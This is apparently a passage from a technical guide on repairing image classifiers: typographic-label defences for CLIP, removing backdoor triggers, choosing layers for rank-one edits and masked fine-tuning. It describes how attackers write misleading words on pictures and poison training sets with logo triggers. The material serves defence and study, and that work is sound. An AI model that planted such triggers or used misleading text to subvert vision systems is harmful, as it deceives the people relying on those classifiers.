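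The gradient of the loss would produce both effects, as in the earlier example of the police van. A training step on the labelled teapot raises the "teapot" logit and lowers the "iPod" logit, and both changes carry over to similar pictures. The lower "iPod" logit helps with a labelled mug but makes a real iPod harder to recognise. The higher "teapot" logit can cause the model to classify the labelled mug as a teapot. Santurkar and colleagues likewise suggest that global fine-tuning may have worked by adjusting the scores of whole classes.

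Six objects are too few to show that the edit is reliable. A repair that failed on a third of all objects would still fix all six about 9% of the time. The test also used only one word, "iPod", which the edit maps to a blank surface. CLIP might still respond to other words, such as "pizza", which an attacker could write instead.

### Later defences against written labels

More recent work tries to protect CLIP against any written word and tests the result on many more pictures. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) describes three early approaches. One applies a learned transformation to CLIP's output. Another, PAINT, fine-tunes CLIP on pictures with added text and then averages the new weights with the originals. The third, from *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP* (2023), learns an extra token to put before each class name and leaves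 CLIP's weights unchanged.

Newer defences switch off the parts of CLIP that process text in pictures. Each attention layer in a vision transformer contains several attention heads, which gather different information from the picture. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) added text to the bottom of 10,000 photographs and ranked the heads by how much of their attention went to it. Working down the ranking, they blocked heads from passing information to the class token, keeping a change only if it improved accuracy on pictures with misleading text. They stopped before accuracy on ordinary pictures had fallen by one percentage point.

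Across five sizes of CLIP, this disabled between 4.5% and 10.1% of the heads. Accuracy rose by 17 to 22 points on pictures from 100 ImageNet classes, each with the name of a wrong class written on it, but accuracy at recognising words fell by 8 to 30 points. Hufe and colleagues therefore recommend these models only where the risk from misleading text outweighs the loss of reading ability.

Adding misleading text to the images in a melanoma test lowered the accuracy of a CLIP model for skin lesions from 84.1% to 62.1%. Disabling the attention heads that process text in images raised it to 81.4%.

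Hufe and colleagues also tried a much simpler defence, which finds any text in a picture and blurs it before the picture goes to CLIP. It did better than disabling heads at all five model sizes (79.6% against 68.8% in one case) and changed accuracy on ordinary pictures by no more than 0.3 points. The text detector has to run on every new picture, but where that is practical, an engineer may not need to change the model.

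In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) choose the heads differently. They break each head's output into simpler features, then look at the pictures that activate each feature most strongly. If those pictures have little in common except writing, the head probably responds to text. This method needs no class labels. A second version disables a head only when its output is unusually large compared with its output on text-free pictures, so it should have little effect on most ordinary pictures. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five sizes of CLIP. The last three columns show results on sets of pictures with misleading text.

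| Defence | Ordinary pictures | RTA-100 (1,000 pictures) | Disentangling (171) | PAINT (110) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5 | 55.1 | 45.6 | 55.1 |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4 | 63.6 | 67.8 | 67.8 |
| Dyslexify | 81.3 | 66.1 | 63.7 | 70.9 |
| Liu and colleagues, heads always off | 80.5 | 69.9 | 82.4 | 70.9 |
| Liu and colleagues, heads off only when unusually active | 81.4 | 67.7 | 76.8 | 68.4 |

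The second version recovers nearly all the accuracy lost on ordinary pictures but loses 2 to 6 points on pictures with text. Even the best methods misclassify about three in ten RTA-100 pictures, though some of those errors may be unrelated to the text. The one-layer edit scored perfectly on six objects, but none of these studies included it, so it has not been tested in a comparable way.

Many larger systems that answer questions about pictures use CLIP to process the image. Hufe and colleagues warn that their defence may protect such systems less, because they also use the vectors for individual patches, which still contain information about the text. But *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports that a similar intervention on the image encoders of several such systems made their answers substantially more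 accurate when pictures contained misleading text.

### Implanted triggers

An attacker can also plant a cue by adding a few pictures to the training set that carry a particular pattern and a false label. The network learns to return that label whenever the pattern appears and otherwise behaves normally. Yang and colleagues created such networks for their 2026 study by blending a Firefox logo into 0.1% of the ImageNet training pictures and 1% of those in CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. They labeled all the altered pictures as one chosen class.

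They then repaired the networks, all ResNet-18s, with one to 20 cleansed pictures. The fixed version of the edit always changes the last convolutional layer, while the dynamic version uses a separate calculation to pick the layer. Fine-tuning changed only the last convolutional layer, so the study did not test global fine-tuning. Trigger success is how often the network assigns pictures with the logo to the attacker's class. All figures are percentages.

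| Repair (number of cleansed pictures) | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 trigger success | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet trigger success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.67 | 99.94 | 69.05 | 87.24 |
| Fine-tuning (1) | 90.83 | 73.07 | 65.95 | 79.91 |
| Fine-tuning (20) | 91.58 | 13.22 | 68.42 | 21.86 |
| Fixed edit (1) | 92.93 | 2.57 | 67.87 | 3.01 |
| Dynamic edit (1) | 93.65 | 1.34 | 66.77 | 1.61 |
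| Dynamic edit (20) | 93.61 | 0.26 | 68.84 | 0.12 |

The fairest comparison is between the fixed edit and fine-tuning with one picture, because both change the same layer. On ImageNet, the edit cut trigger success to 3.01%, while fine-tuning cut it only to 79.91%. The edited network was also more accurate on ordinary pictures.

The advantage of the dynamic edit is less clear with one picture. It cut trigger success on ImageNet to 1.61%, but accuracy fell by 2.28 points, about nine times the loss that the 2021 comparison allowed. Fine-tuning with 20 pictures kept accuracy 1.65 points higher but left the trigger working in more than a fifth of cases. The dynamic edit is the better choice when 20 cleansed pictures are available, because it then beat fine-tuning on both measures and lost only 0.21 points of accuracy.

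The results also depend on the trigger. With a different logo on ImageNet, trigger success was 15.24% after the fixed edit with one picture and 6.15% after the dynamic edit, which again lowered accuracy by more than two percentage points. With 20 pictures, trigger success was 1.73% after the dynamic edit and 20.23% after fine-tuning.

A useful repair must also work when the trigger looks different or appears elsewhere. Yang and colleagues trained one network with the logo in several positions, then edited it using a single picture with the logo at the bottom right. Trigger success fell from over 99% to 6.4% for that position and to 9.0–9.5% for three others. A convolution applies the same weights across the picture, so an edit for one position should partly transfer to others. In a similar test with fainter and stronger logos, trigger success fell to 5.2–7.9%.

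Trigger success counts only pictures that the network assigns to the attacker's class. If a repaired network labelled a lizard with the logo as a frog, the attack would have failed, but the network would still be wrong. An engineer should therefore also measure how often the network correctly labels pictures with the trigger.

### A logo that favours the right class

In another experiment, Yang and colleagues put a logo on 60% of the training pictures in one ImageNet class and left the labels correct. The network then recognised that class more often when the logo was present. The table gives accuracy in percent. P-ClArC is an earlier method that suppresses the cue by adding a module to the network.

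| Repair (number of cleansed pictures) | All classes | Affected class without logo | Affected class with logo | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.04 | 81.25 | 91.66 | 10.41 |
| Fine-tuning (20) | 68.18 | 64.58 | 74.99 | 10.41 |
| P-ClArC (20) | 66.84 | 8.32 | 10.91 | 2.59 |
| Fixed edit (1) | 67.64 | 81.25 | 87.50 | 6.25 |
| Dynamic edit (1) | 67.50 | 81.66 | 85.83 | 4.17 |
| Dynamic edit (20) | 68.94 | 81.25 | 83.33 | 2.08 |

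The gap between accuracy with and without the logo should be judged alongside the accuracy without it. P-ClArC nearly closed the gap, but only because the network could hardly recognise the class any more. The dynamic edit with 20 pictures was a successful repair, because accuracy without the logo stayed the same and accuracy with it fell almost to that level. Fine-tuning left the gap unchanged and made the network worse at recognising the class. On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning widened the gap from 5.58 to 10.65 points.

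The ImageNet test was small. Most of the percentages for the affected class are multiples of 1/48, which suggests each set had about 48 pictures. If so, the edit reduced the gap from five pictures to one, and the fixed and dynamic edits with one exemplar also differed by about one picture. The larger changes are more convincing, such as the roughly eight pictures without a logo that the network no longer recognised after fine-tuning.

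Natural backgrounds can mislead a classifier in the same way. Waterbirds is a dataset of land birds and water birds in which the background usually matches the kind of bird, so a network can learn to rely on the background. A ResNet-34 reached 87.70% accuracy overall but only 62.90% on its worst combination of bird and background. With ten cleansed pictures, the dynamic edit raised the worst-case accuracy to 69.18%, while fine-tuning raised it to 63.12%. The edit left overall accuracy almost unchanged at 87.68%, but the network still misclassified about three in ten pictures in the worst combination.

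### Colored patches on skin lesions

Yang and colleagues also repaired a network's reliance on a cue that nobody had planted. In ISIC, a collection of skin-lesion photographs, some pictures of benign lesions include colored patches. The network, trained to tell benign from malignant lesions, had learned to treat a patch as a sign that the lesion was benign. To make the cleansed pictures, they covered each patch by hand with skin from elsewhere in the same photograph.

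| Repair (number of cleansed pictures) | Overall accuracy | Without patches | With patches | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.0 | 61.5 | 87.5 | 26.0 |
| Fine-tuning (10) | 79.5 | 62.0 | 83.0 | 21.0 |
| Fine-tuning (20) | 80.5 | 53.0 | 64.5 | 11.5 |
| Fixed edit (10) | 79.5 | 60.0 | 64.5 | 4.5 |
| Dynamic edit (10) | 80.0 | 61.0 | 62.5 | 1.5 |

The dynamic edit almost removed the gap, but only by lowering accuracy on pictures with patches from 87.5% to 62.5%. Accuracy on pictures without patches barely changed, from 61.5% to 61.0%. The network stopped using the patch but got no better at classifying the lesion itself. A one-layer edit can't be expected to do more, because its target is the network's own response to the cleansed picture.

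Fine-tuning with 20 pictures had the best overall accuracy, but it lowered accuracy on pictures without patches by 8.5 points and left a much larger gap. An engineer who looked only at overall accuracy would have chosen the wrong repair.

None of these figures measures the most dangerous error, calling a malignant lesion benign because there is a patch next to it. An engineer could test for this before and after the repair by pasting patches into photographs of malignant lesions and counting how many diagnoses change.

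### Does removing a cue suit a rank-one edit better?

Yang and colleagues argue that a rank-one edit is better suited to removing a learned cue than to adapting a network to something new. Their main argument concerns the span of the stored keys, the set of all vectors that weighted sums of those keys can produce. If the training pictures included the trigger, its key is one of the stored keys and so lies in their span. Something new, such as snow on a road, may produce a key partly outside the span. They call the outside part the residual, *r*, and claim that *C* can't account for it and that the edit therefore disturbs what the layer had already learned.

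This is hard to square with the formula for the edit, which uses *C*⁻¹. The residual is perpendicular to every stored key, so

*Cr* = Σ_i *k*_i(*k*_iᵀ*r*) = 0

If *C*⁻¹ exists, *C* turns no nonzero vector into zero, so the stored keys span the whole space and no new key can have a residual. This is likely at a layer with 512 input features and millions of stored keys, unless a feature was zero in every ordinary picture.

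The published proof avoids the problem by replacing *C* with *C* + λ*I*, where *I* is the identity matrix and λ is a small positive number. This matrix always has an inverse, and multiplying *r* by that inverse gives *r*/λ. This vector can be very large, but it is still perpendicular to every stored key, so it doesn't change the layer's output for any of them.

A small example shows that a residual makes the stored keys easier to protect. In this example, the stored keys are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and λ is 0.01. The table gives the shift in the output for each key as a share of the change the edit makes for the new key.

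| New key | Residual | Shift for each stored key | Shift for an unseen key (0, 0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | None | 50% | 0% |
| (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | 1% | 98% |

When the new key has a residual, a part that no stored key shares, the edit can respond almost entirely to that part. However, if a picture was not used to compute *C* and its features point in the same direction as the residual, the edit will change it strongly and *C* will not protect it. In a snow repair, this would help with pictures of buses on snowy roads but could do harm with pictures of ski slopes.

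Yang and colleagues then argue that cue removal avoids the residual because the new key is one of the stored keys. That is true by definition, but for a linear layer and a single key it makes no difference to the edit. Adding the new key to an invertible *C* gives

(*C* + *k*∗*k*∗ᵀ)⁻¹*k*∗ = *C*⁻¹*k*∗ / (1 + *k*∗ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*∗)

The right-hand side is the old direction divided by a number, which cancels out of the rank-one formula. In the earlier two-feature example, adding the snow key to *C* would leave the update's row at (0.2, 0.8). Many trigger pictures with slightly different keys would change *C* in other ways, but the argument about the span doesn't cover those changes.

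Yang and colleagues also argue that an edit needs a minimum number of examples. They assume that the squared error in estimating a new key from *m* examples is at most δ/*m*, where δ measures how much the new pictures vary, and conclude that a squared error below ε² requires at least δ/ε² examples. But an upper limit on the error shows how many examples are enough, not how many are necessary, and the snow edit of 2021 worked across several classes with one exemplar. Yang and colleagues claim that a network trained on both clean and corrupted pictures avoids this requirement. Their proof assumes a training loss that compares the network's output with the desired key, whereas ordinary classifier training compares predictions with labels.

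Cue removal may also be easier for a simpler reason. A planted logo looks much the same every time, and training rewarded the network for detecting it, so its keys are probably similar from one picture to the next. An edit based on one picture should then also apply to the logo in others. Snow varies with light, depth and texture, so its keys probably vary more.

The 2021 results are consistent with this, since the "iPod" edit fixed every error and the snow edit did not. But the "iPod" test used six objects against a plain background, while the snow test used about 130 street scenes. Yang and colleagues tested only the removal of cues, so their experiments don't answer the question either. A direct test would edit a network to ignore a trigger, then edit the same network to accept an unfamiliar texture, using the same layer and number of exemplars, and compare how much each edit reduced accuracy.

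## Choosing which layer to change

The snow and "iPod" edits and the fixed edit in the tests with implanted triggers all changed the last convolutional layer, but an engineer can compute a one-layer edit for any convolution and can fine-tune any layer. The choice of layer affects how far the repair generalizes and what else it disturbs.

### What changes with depth

The patch of the picture that influences a single feature grows with depth. In VGG16, every convolution combines a 3 × 3 neighbourhood, and a pooling step after every two or three convolutions halves the width of the grid. In a picture 224 pixels wide, a feature from the first convolution therefore depends on a patch 3 pixels wide, while the patch is 76 pixels wide for the ninth convolution and 196 for the thirteenth and last.

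A 3-pixel patch can contain an edge or a pale speckle, but it is too small to show whether the speckle belongs to snow, a cloud or a white shirt. Nearly every class depends on these features. An edit at this depth would change the output for clouds and shirts almost as much as for snow, because their keys are nearly the same and *C* can't separate keys that point in the same direction.

Features in later layers are closer to whole concepts and, eventually, to classes. Snow on the ground and a white shirt can have clearly different keys in these layers, which makes a local repair possible. But a late key for snow also reflects nearby objects, so a snow key taken from a picture of a police van may fit the snow around a traffic light less well.

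The number of layers after the edited one also matters. A change to an early layer passes through all the later ones, which can weaken or amplify it. Only three layers follow VGG16's last convolution.

### The 2021 comparison of layers

Santurkar and colleagues tried the ninth, eleventh, twelfth and thirteenth convolutions of VGG16, and three layers in each ResNet. They had dropped earlier layers after both editing and fine-tuning did worse there in initial experiments.

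One experiment tested the effect of depth by repairing the ImageNet VGG16 at each of the four layers with ten exemplars, using concepts from the COCO segmentation model in the snow and graffiti styles. Editing corrected more errors at deeper layers, both in the target class and in other classes with the concept. Local fine-tuning also improved with depth on the target class, where it worked best at the second-to-last convolution, but it got worse on other classes with the concept.

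Late features may be closely tied to classes, which would explain the fine-tuning result. Training a late layer on police vans can then raise the "police van" score efficiently, but also raises it for other vehicles on snow. An engineer who judged layers by the target class alone would pick one where fine-tuning does more harm to other classes.

The result for editing is harder to explain because a repair that exceeded the 0.25-point limit on accuracy loss at every setting was again counted as correcting nothing. Edits to early layers may therefore have been either too weak or too damaging.

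The comparison also covers only the later part of one network and two changes of texture. It supports editing the last convolution by default for repairs like the snow one, but it can't show that a later layer is better for every failure.

### A search in a vision transformer

In 2024, Yang and colleagues ran a similar search in a ViT-B/16, a vision transformer with 12 blocks. They fine-tuned three consecutive blocks at a time (1–3, 2–4 and so on up to 10–12), changing either the feed-forward layers or the attention layers. They averaged the results over 100 pictures of volleyballs that the network had labelled "basketball".

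Changing the feed-forward layers in blocks 8 to 10 gave the best trade-off between generalization and locality. Changing attention layers harmed locality, possibly because attention controls how information moves between patches, so a change there can affect the whole image even if the error comes from one object.

The best group stopped two blocks short of the end, which resembles the 2021 finding that local fine-tuning worked best on the target class at the second-to-last convolution. Neither result shows where a rank-one edit of a transformer would work best. The search also measured generalization by whether the repair corrected other volleyballs, so it didn't test whether the repair helped other classes that share a concept.

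Yang and colleagues then used blocks 8 to 10 for the rest of their study. Their method picks which rows or columns of the weight matrices in those layers to change. Their tests included oil paintings and objects under stage lights, but they report no separate layer search for these. They also tested ROME, a rank-one editing method from language models, which generalized poorly. However, they applied it to the last feed-forward layer, so its poor result may be partly due to the choice of layer.

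### Different failures need different layers

The best layer also depends on what has changed in the pictures. In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned one block of a network at a time, with the rest frozen, and compared three kinds of change. Corruptions such as blur alter the whole input. New subtypes, such as vegetables missing from the training data, alter the features of a class. The third kind alters the relation between features and labels, for instance when a background no longer matches the kind of bird in front of it.

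A small network shows why the best layer might differ. Suppose its output is

*f*(*x*) = *v*ᵀφ(*Bx*)

where *B* holds the weights of the first layer, *v* those of the last, and φ is a ReLU. If a corruption multiplies every input by an invertible matrix *A*, replacing *B* with *BA*⁻¹ cancels it exactly, because *BA*⁻¹*Ax* = *Bx*. Changing only *v* may not be enough. If *B* reads only the first of two input numbers and the corruption swaps them, the number that the network needs never reaches *v*.

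Now suppose the inputs stay the same but every correct output is multiplied by a number *t*. Replacing *v* with *tv* solves the problem. Changing only *B* can fail, for instance if every entry of *v* is positive and *t* is negative. The ReLU never returns a negative number, so no choice of *B* can then make the output negative.

The experiments followed the same pattern. The table gives percentage accuracy on the changed pictures. Lee and colleagues used validation images to choose the single block.

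| Change | Best part to tune | Dataset | That part alone | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted pictures | First block | CIFAR-10-C | 82.8 | 79.9 |
| | | ImageNet-C | 51.6 | 50.7 |
| New subtypes | A middle block | Living-17 | 93.2 | 92.8 |
| | | Entity-30 | 81.2 | 79.3 |
| Reversed labels | Last layer | CIFAR-Flip | 93.8 | 85.9 |
| Misleading cue | Last layer | Waterbirds | 89.9 | 88.0 |
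| | | CelebA | 86.2 | 82.2 |

On all seven datasets, tuning one part of the model beat tuning the whole model, though by less than one point on two of them. On CIFAR-10-C, tuning the first block helped even with one image per class, and its advantage shrank with more data.

Two tests on a CLIP ViT-B/16 showed that the right layer to tune can vary within one architecture. On tissue slides from a new hospital, where the lighting differs, tuning only the layer that turns patches into vectors gave 95.6%, compared with 87.5% for the last three blocks. On satellite images from other regions and years, tuning the last three blocks did better, with 44.9% compared with 36.0% for the early layer.

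The advantage of the first block on corrupted pictures is compatible with the 2021 result, in which early layers did worse. Blur affects the whole picture, so the same correction is useful everywhere in it. Snow on a road affects one concept, and the repair has to leave clouds and shirts alone, which is difficult to do by changing early features.

The studies also measured different things. Lee and colleagues reported accuracy only on the changed pictures, so their results don't show how much tuning early layers would disturb a network that has to handle ordinary pictures too. They also had labelled pictures from every class. With exemplars from only one class, tuning the last layer would raise that class's score on many other images, so it is a poor way to remove a cue, even though it worked best on Waterbirds.

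### Choosing the layer by attribution

Trying every layer takes time, so Yang and colleagues proposed a way to predict the best one. Their 2026 method starts from a picture with the misleading cue, *x̃*, and a cleansed copy, *x*. The network's score for a class differs between the two, and the method attributes this gap to the features at each layer. If *h*_i is one feature and *q* is the score, its attribution is

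*M*_i = (*h*_i(*x*) − *h*_i(*x̃*)) × (average of ∂*q*/∂*h*_i between *x̃* and *x*)

The first factor is how much the feature changes when the cue disappears. The second is how strongly the score responds to that feature, averaged over blends of the two pictures. Yang and colleagues use only two blends to save time.

The attributions at each layer should add up to the whole gap, *q*(*x*) − *q*(*x̃*). This puts the layers on a common scale, but it also means that the sum can't show which layer to edit. The method therefore combines the attributions with *C*⁻¹*k*∗, the direction of the rank-one update, and scores each layer by the size of the result:

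score = ‖*M*(*C*⁻¹*k*∗)ᵀ‖ = ‖*M*‖ × ‖*C*⁻¹*k*∗‖

The score is higher where a few features account for the gap. For a gap of 0.7, ‖*M*‖ is 0.5 in a layer with two features whose attributions are 0.4 and 0.3, but 0.26 in a layer with seven features at 0.1 each. The score is also higher where the cue's key is unusual, and an edit can change unusual keys with less disturbance.

The method makes a rank-one edit to the highest-scoring layer and measures the network's overall accuracy. If the total drop in accuracy is within a set limit, it keeps the edit, recomputes the scores and edits the layer that now scores highest. It stops when the gap is small enough or when an edit would exceed the limit. In the second case, it returns the last version that was within the limit. The limit was 3 percentage points for triggers, 5 for the skin lesions and 7 for logos that favour the right class. These are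 all far looser than the 0.25 points allowed in 2021.

The theoretical case for the score is incomplete. Yang and colleagues present it as an estimate of how much a small edit would reduce the gap, but a product of two lengths doesn't measure whether the edit moves the features in a helpful direction. The score also depends on the scale of each layer's features. Multiplying a layer's inputs by ten and dividing its weights by ten would leave the network's predictions unchanged but divide the score by ten. The method's value therefore depends on how well it predicts the results of real edits.

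#### How often it finds the best layer

Yang and colleagues checked the predictions by editing each candidate layer separately and ranking the results. The table shows how often the best layer was among those with the highest scores.

| Network | Networks tested | Candidate layers | Highest score | Top three | Top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 5 | 8 | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-34 | 5 | 16 | 80% | 80% | 100% |
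| EfficientNet-B4 | 2 | 12 | 50% | 100% | 100% |

The highest-scoring layer was the best one to change in nine of the 12 networks, whereas random picks would find the best layer in about one. This is good evidence that the score helps identify the best layer, though 12 networks is a small sample. The table has no row for always picking the last layer, which is the alternative an engineer would actually consider.

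#### Whether it beats the last layer

The next table compares repairs that choose layers by attribution with repairs that always edit the last layer. Each figure is the first result minus the second, in percentage points. Reliance on the cue is measured by trigger success in the first four rows and by the gap between accuracy with and without the cue in the others. Each repair used one cleansed picture, except those for the skin lesions, which used ten.

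| Test | Overall accuracy | Reliance on the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox trigger, CIFAR-10 | +0.72 | −1.23 |
| Firefox trigger, ImageNet | −1.10 | −1.40 |
| Second trigger, CIFAR-10 | +0.05 | −3.84 |
| Second trigger, ImageNet | +0.68 | −9.09 |
| Logo favouring the right class, CIFAR-10 | −0.26 | −0.37 |
| Logo favouring the right class, ImageNet | −0.14 | −2.08 |
| Colored patches on skin lesions | +0.50 | −3.00 |

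Choosing layers by attribution reduced reliance on the cue in all seven tests but lowered overall accuracy in three. With the Firefox trigger on ImageNet, it lowered trigger success by 1.40 points and accuracy by 1.10 points, or about 550 of the 50,000 test images. Many engineers would prefer to change the last layer in that case.

The weakest result was for the CIFAR-10 logo that favours the right class, where the gap shrank by only 0.37 points, or about four pictures in a class of 1,000. The last-layer edit was also more accurate on pictures of that class without the logo (96.65% against 94.29%).

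On Waterbirds, by contrast, changing the chosen layers gave 69.18% accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background, compared with 66.84% for changing the last layer, at almost the same overall accuracy. Changing the chosen layers also worked slightly better on handwritten digits with an irrelevant patch above or below them.

These comparisons don't isolate the choice of layer. The attribution method can move to a different layer after each round, so it may change several, while the fixed version changes only one. Some of the improvement could come from having more weights to adjust. A cleaner test would compare a single edit at the highest-scoring layer with a single edit at the last layer.

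### Does locating a fault show where to repair it?

Tuning one part of a network can sometimes repair a fault in another. Lee and colleagues added noise to the weights of one part of a ResNet-26, then tuned each part separately. When the noise was in the last layer, tuning the third block worked as well as tuning the last layer itself (92.0% accuracy against 91.8%). But when the noise was in the first block, tuning that block restored accuracy to 92.5%, while tuning the last layer reached only 33.7%.

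Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, examined the question in GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters. They took 652 facts that the model could complete correctly, such as the country Paris is in, and used causal tracing to locate each one. They first added noise to the model's representation of "Paris", which made the answer "France" much less likely. Then they copied features from the run without noise into a few neighbouring layers and measured how far the probability of "France" recovered. A large recovery suggests that those layers carry the fact.

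They then used ROME to replace each fact with a false one, editing at nine different layers. Larger recovery at a layer did not generally predict a more successful edit there, so localization was a poor guide to where to edit. The correlation between recovery and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, ROME's usual choice, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

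ROME's average success was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so much of the variation behind the 94.7% figure probably comes from that layer's lower success. This left little variation for causal tracing to explain. Still, Hase and colleagues report similar results with other editing methods, measures of success, models and datasets.

Tracing was more informative in a task called Fact Forcing, where the noise stays in the input and the edit has to restore the true answer. A visual repair is more like this task than like replacing a fact, because the snow or the written label disturbs the input and the edit tries to restore the response to the ordinary picture. But even in Fact Forcing, the choice of layer predicted success much better than the tracing results did, and always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than following the traces.

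Causal tracing would also need adaptation for a network like VGG16. Copying a layer's entire output from the run on the ordinary picture into the run on the altered picture would restore the ordinary prediction at any depth, because the later layers receive no other input. An engineer would have to copy only some of the output's locations or features to learn anything about where the problem lies.

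The evidence for using the attribution score in visual repairs is stronger because Yang and colleagues compared the score directly with the results of edits. However, it failed to identify the best layer in a quarter of the networks, so it is better for shortlisting layers than for selecting one.

### Choosing a layer with validation images

An engineer can test the candidate layers directly. At the 2021 speed of just over a minute per run, trying five settings at each of 16 layers would take about an hour and a half. The procedure below combines the checks from the 2021 comparison with the later findings.

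1. **List the candidates.** For a concept that changes in part of the picture, start with the last few convolutions, or with the feed-forward layers in the later blocks of a transformer. In a ResNet, use the last convolution of each block. Add an early layer if the problem affects the whole picture, as blur does. If the list is long and an exemplar pair is available, keep the five layers with the highest attribution scores, along with the last convolution for comparison.

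2. **Prepare validation images for all three groups of classes.** For the altered pictures, use a different texture from the one in the exemplars. Include some classes for which the concept is good evidence, such as skis for snow.

3. **Try several learning rates at every layer.** A rate that suits one layer can be too weak or too damaging at another. Search separately for editing and fine-tuning, because the best layer for one may be a poor choice for the other.

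4. **Set the limit on damage before comparing repairs.** Discard every candidate that breaks too many correct predictions, counting images and not just the change in average accuracy. From the rest, pick the one that corrects the most errors in other classes with the concept, provided that it also repairs the target class.

5. **Check whether the winner's lead could be luck.** Compare it with the default layer on the same images, and count those that only one of the two repairs gets right. If the split is five to three, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 73% of the time, so the default is as good a choice. For a split of nine to one, the figure is about 2%. The more layers the engineer has tried, the larger the lead should be, because the best of many candidates is more likely to have been lucky.

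6. **Measure the chosen repair once on the test images.** An engineer who then goes back to pick another layer will need new images for a fair final test.

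## Fine-tuning only selected weights

A one-layer edit changes the chosen layer's weights in a single direction, while fine-tuning can change all of them. Several newer methods fall between the two. Some confine gradient training to a small part of the network. Others train towards a target feature vector, as an edit does, instead of a label.

The usual way to confine training is a mask, which has a one for every weight that may change and a zero for every other weight:

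φ′ = φ + *m* ⊙ Δφ

Here φ stands for the original weights, Δφ for the change that gradient training computes, and *m* for the mask. ⊙ multiplies matching entries, so a zero in the mask leaves the corresponding weight unchanged. Choosing the mask is hard because a weight that matters for one failure may be irrelevant to another.

### Learning which weights to train

Yang and colleagues' 2024 method for vision transformers trains a second network to choose the mask. The mask covers only the feed-forward layers of blocks 8 to 10, which did best in their layer search. Each hidden unit in these layers has a column of weights in *W*, which determines the inputs that activate it, and a row in *W*′, which determines what it adds to the output. The mask frees or freezes whole columns and rows. A ViT-B/16 has 3,072 hidden units per block, so the mask has 18,432 entries for about 14 million weights.

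Fine-tuning only selected weights resembles a one-layer edit more closely than ordinary fine-tuning does. If the mask lets training change only one row of *W*′, the update is rank-one, because it responds to one hidden unit and adds one vector to the output. The one-layer edit computes its direction from *C* and the new key, and that direction can combine many hidden units. A mask can select only individual hidden units, but it can select hundreds of them.

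The second network, called a hypernetwork because its output controls another network, needs many failures to learn from. Yang and colleagues made artificial ones from unlabelled pictures:

1. They pasted a patch of an unrelated picture onto an ordinary one, a technique called CutMix. The patches were 48 to 128 pixels wide, on pictures 224 pixels wide.
2. The hypernetwork took the classifier's features for the patched picture and produced a mask.
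3. Five gradient steps on the freed weights moved the classifier's probabilities for the patched picture towards its probabilities for the original.
4. They adjusted the hypernetwork to lower the remaining difference while freeing as few weights as possible, then restored the classifier and repeated the process with new pictures.

The quantity that the hypernetwork learns to minimise is

KL(*p*_old(*x*) ‖ *p*_new(*x̃*)) + λ Σ_i *m*_i

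where *x* is the original picture, *x̃* the patched one and λ the strength of the sparsity penalty. The first term measures how far the repaired classifier's probabilities for *x̃* still are from the original classifier's probabilities for *x*. The second grows with the number of freed rows and columns. It encourages locality indirectly, without using any pictures whose predictions should stay the same.

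Gradient training doesn't work with a mask of zeros and ones, because a small change in the hypernetwork usually leaves every entry unchanged. Yang and colleagues therefore used a steep but smooth function with values between 0 and 1 during training. They also searched for a good mask for each patched picture, then trained the hypernetwork to reproduce it. Training took about nine hours on one graphics processor.

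To repair a real failure, the engineer passes the misclassified picture through the hypernetwork and selects the weights to change by setting every mask entry above a chosen threshold to one. A higher threshold selects fewer weights. The engineer then fine-tunes the model on the correct label as usual, but only the selected weights change. Fine-tuning stops after 100 steps, or earlier if the loss falls below 0.01, which means the correct label has a probability above 99%.

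The patched picture and its original closely resemble an exemplar pair, but the actual repair uses only the failing picture and its label. An engineer who also has the ordinary version could train the network to match the probabilities it predicts for that version, as the hypernetwork's training does. This would avoid pushing the correct label towards 100% when the network was less certain about the ordinary picture. Yang and colleagues did not test this variant.

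### How well learned masks work

For their benchmark, Yang and colleagues searched Flickr for pictures on which a ViT-B/16's predictions differed strongly from those of a more robust version of the same network. They took the correct label from the robust version's prediction, which two of the researchers checked. They collected 2,354 natural pictures in 16 groups, each with one correct class and one mistaken class, such as ambulances labelled "minibus" or bananas labelled "grocery store". They added two groups of generated pictures, 1,952 in total: 860 oil paintings from 22 classes and 1,092 objects under stage lights from 32 classes.

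Each test repaired the network's error on one picture and measured how many others in its group the network then classified correctly. In the natural groups, this shows only whether the repair helps the target class. The generated groups better show whether it helps with a shared concept because, if their classes are of similar size, at least 95% of the pictures tested come from a different class than the repaired one. For example, a repair on a stage-lit barrel is tested on a stage-lit piano.

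But every picture in a group starts out misclassified, so the generalization score can't fall. It doesn't measure whether repairing the barrel breaks a correctly classified stage-lit picture, the equivalent of the ski in the snow example.

Yang and colleagues tested locality on 2,071 pictures close to the boundary between two classes, because most ImageNet pictures are too easy for a small disturbance to change their predicted labels. This makes the test stricter than a check of overall accuracy. The table shows the other methods' results.

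| Method | What it changes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| KN and SPT | Weights selected by their gradients | Worse trade-off than learned masks |
| LoRA | Attention layers, by adding a product of two small matrices | Weak generalization |
| T-Patcher | One hidden unit added to the last block | Generalization varied greatly from picture to picture |
| KE and MEND | The last three feed-forward layers, with updates from a hypernetwork | Low locality on natural pictures, weak generalization on generated ones |
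| ROME | One matrix in the last block | Weak generalization |

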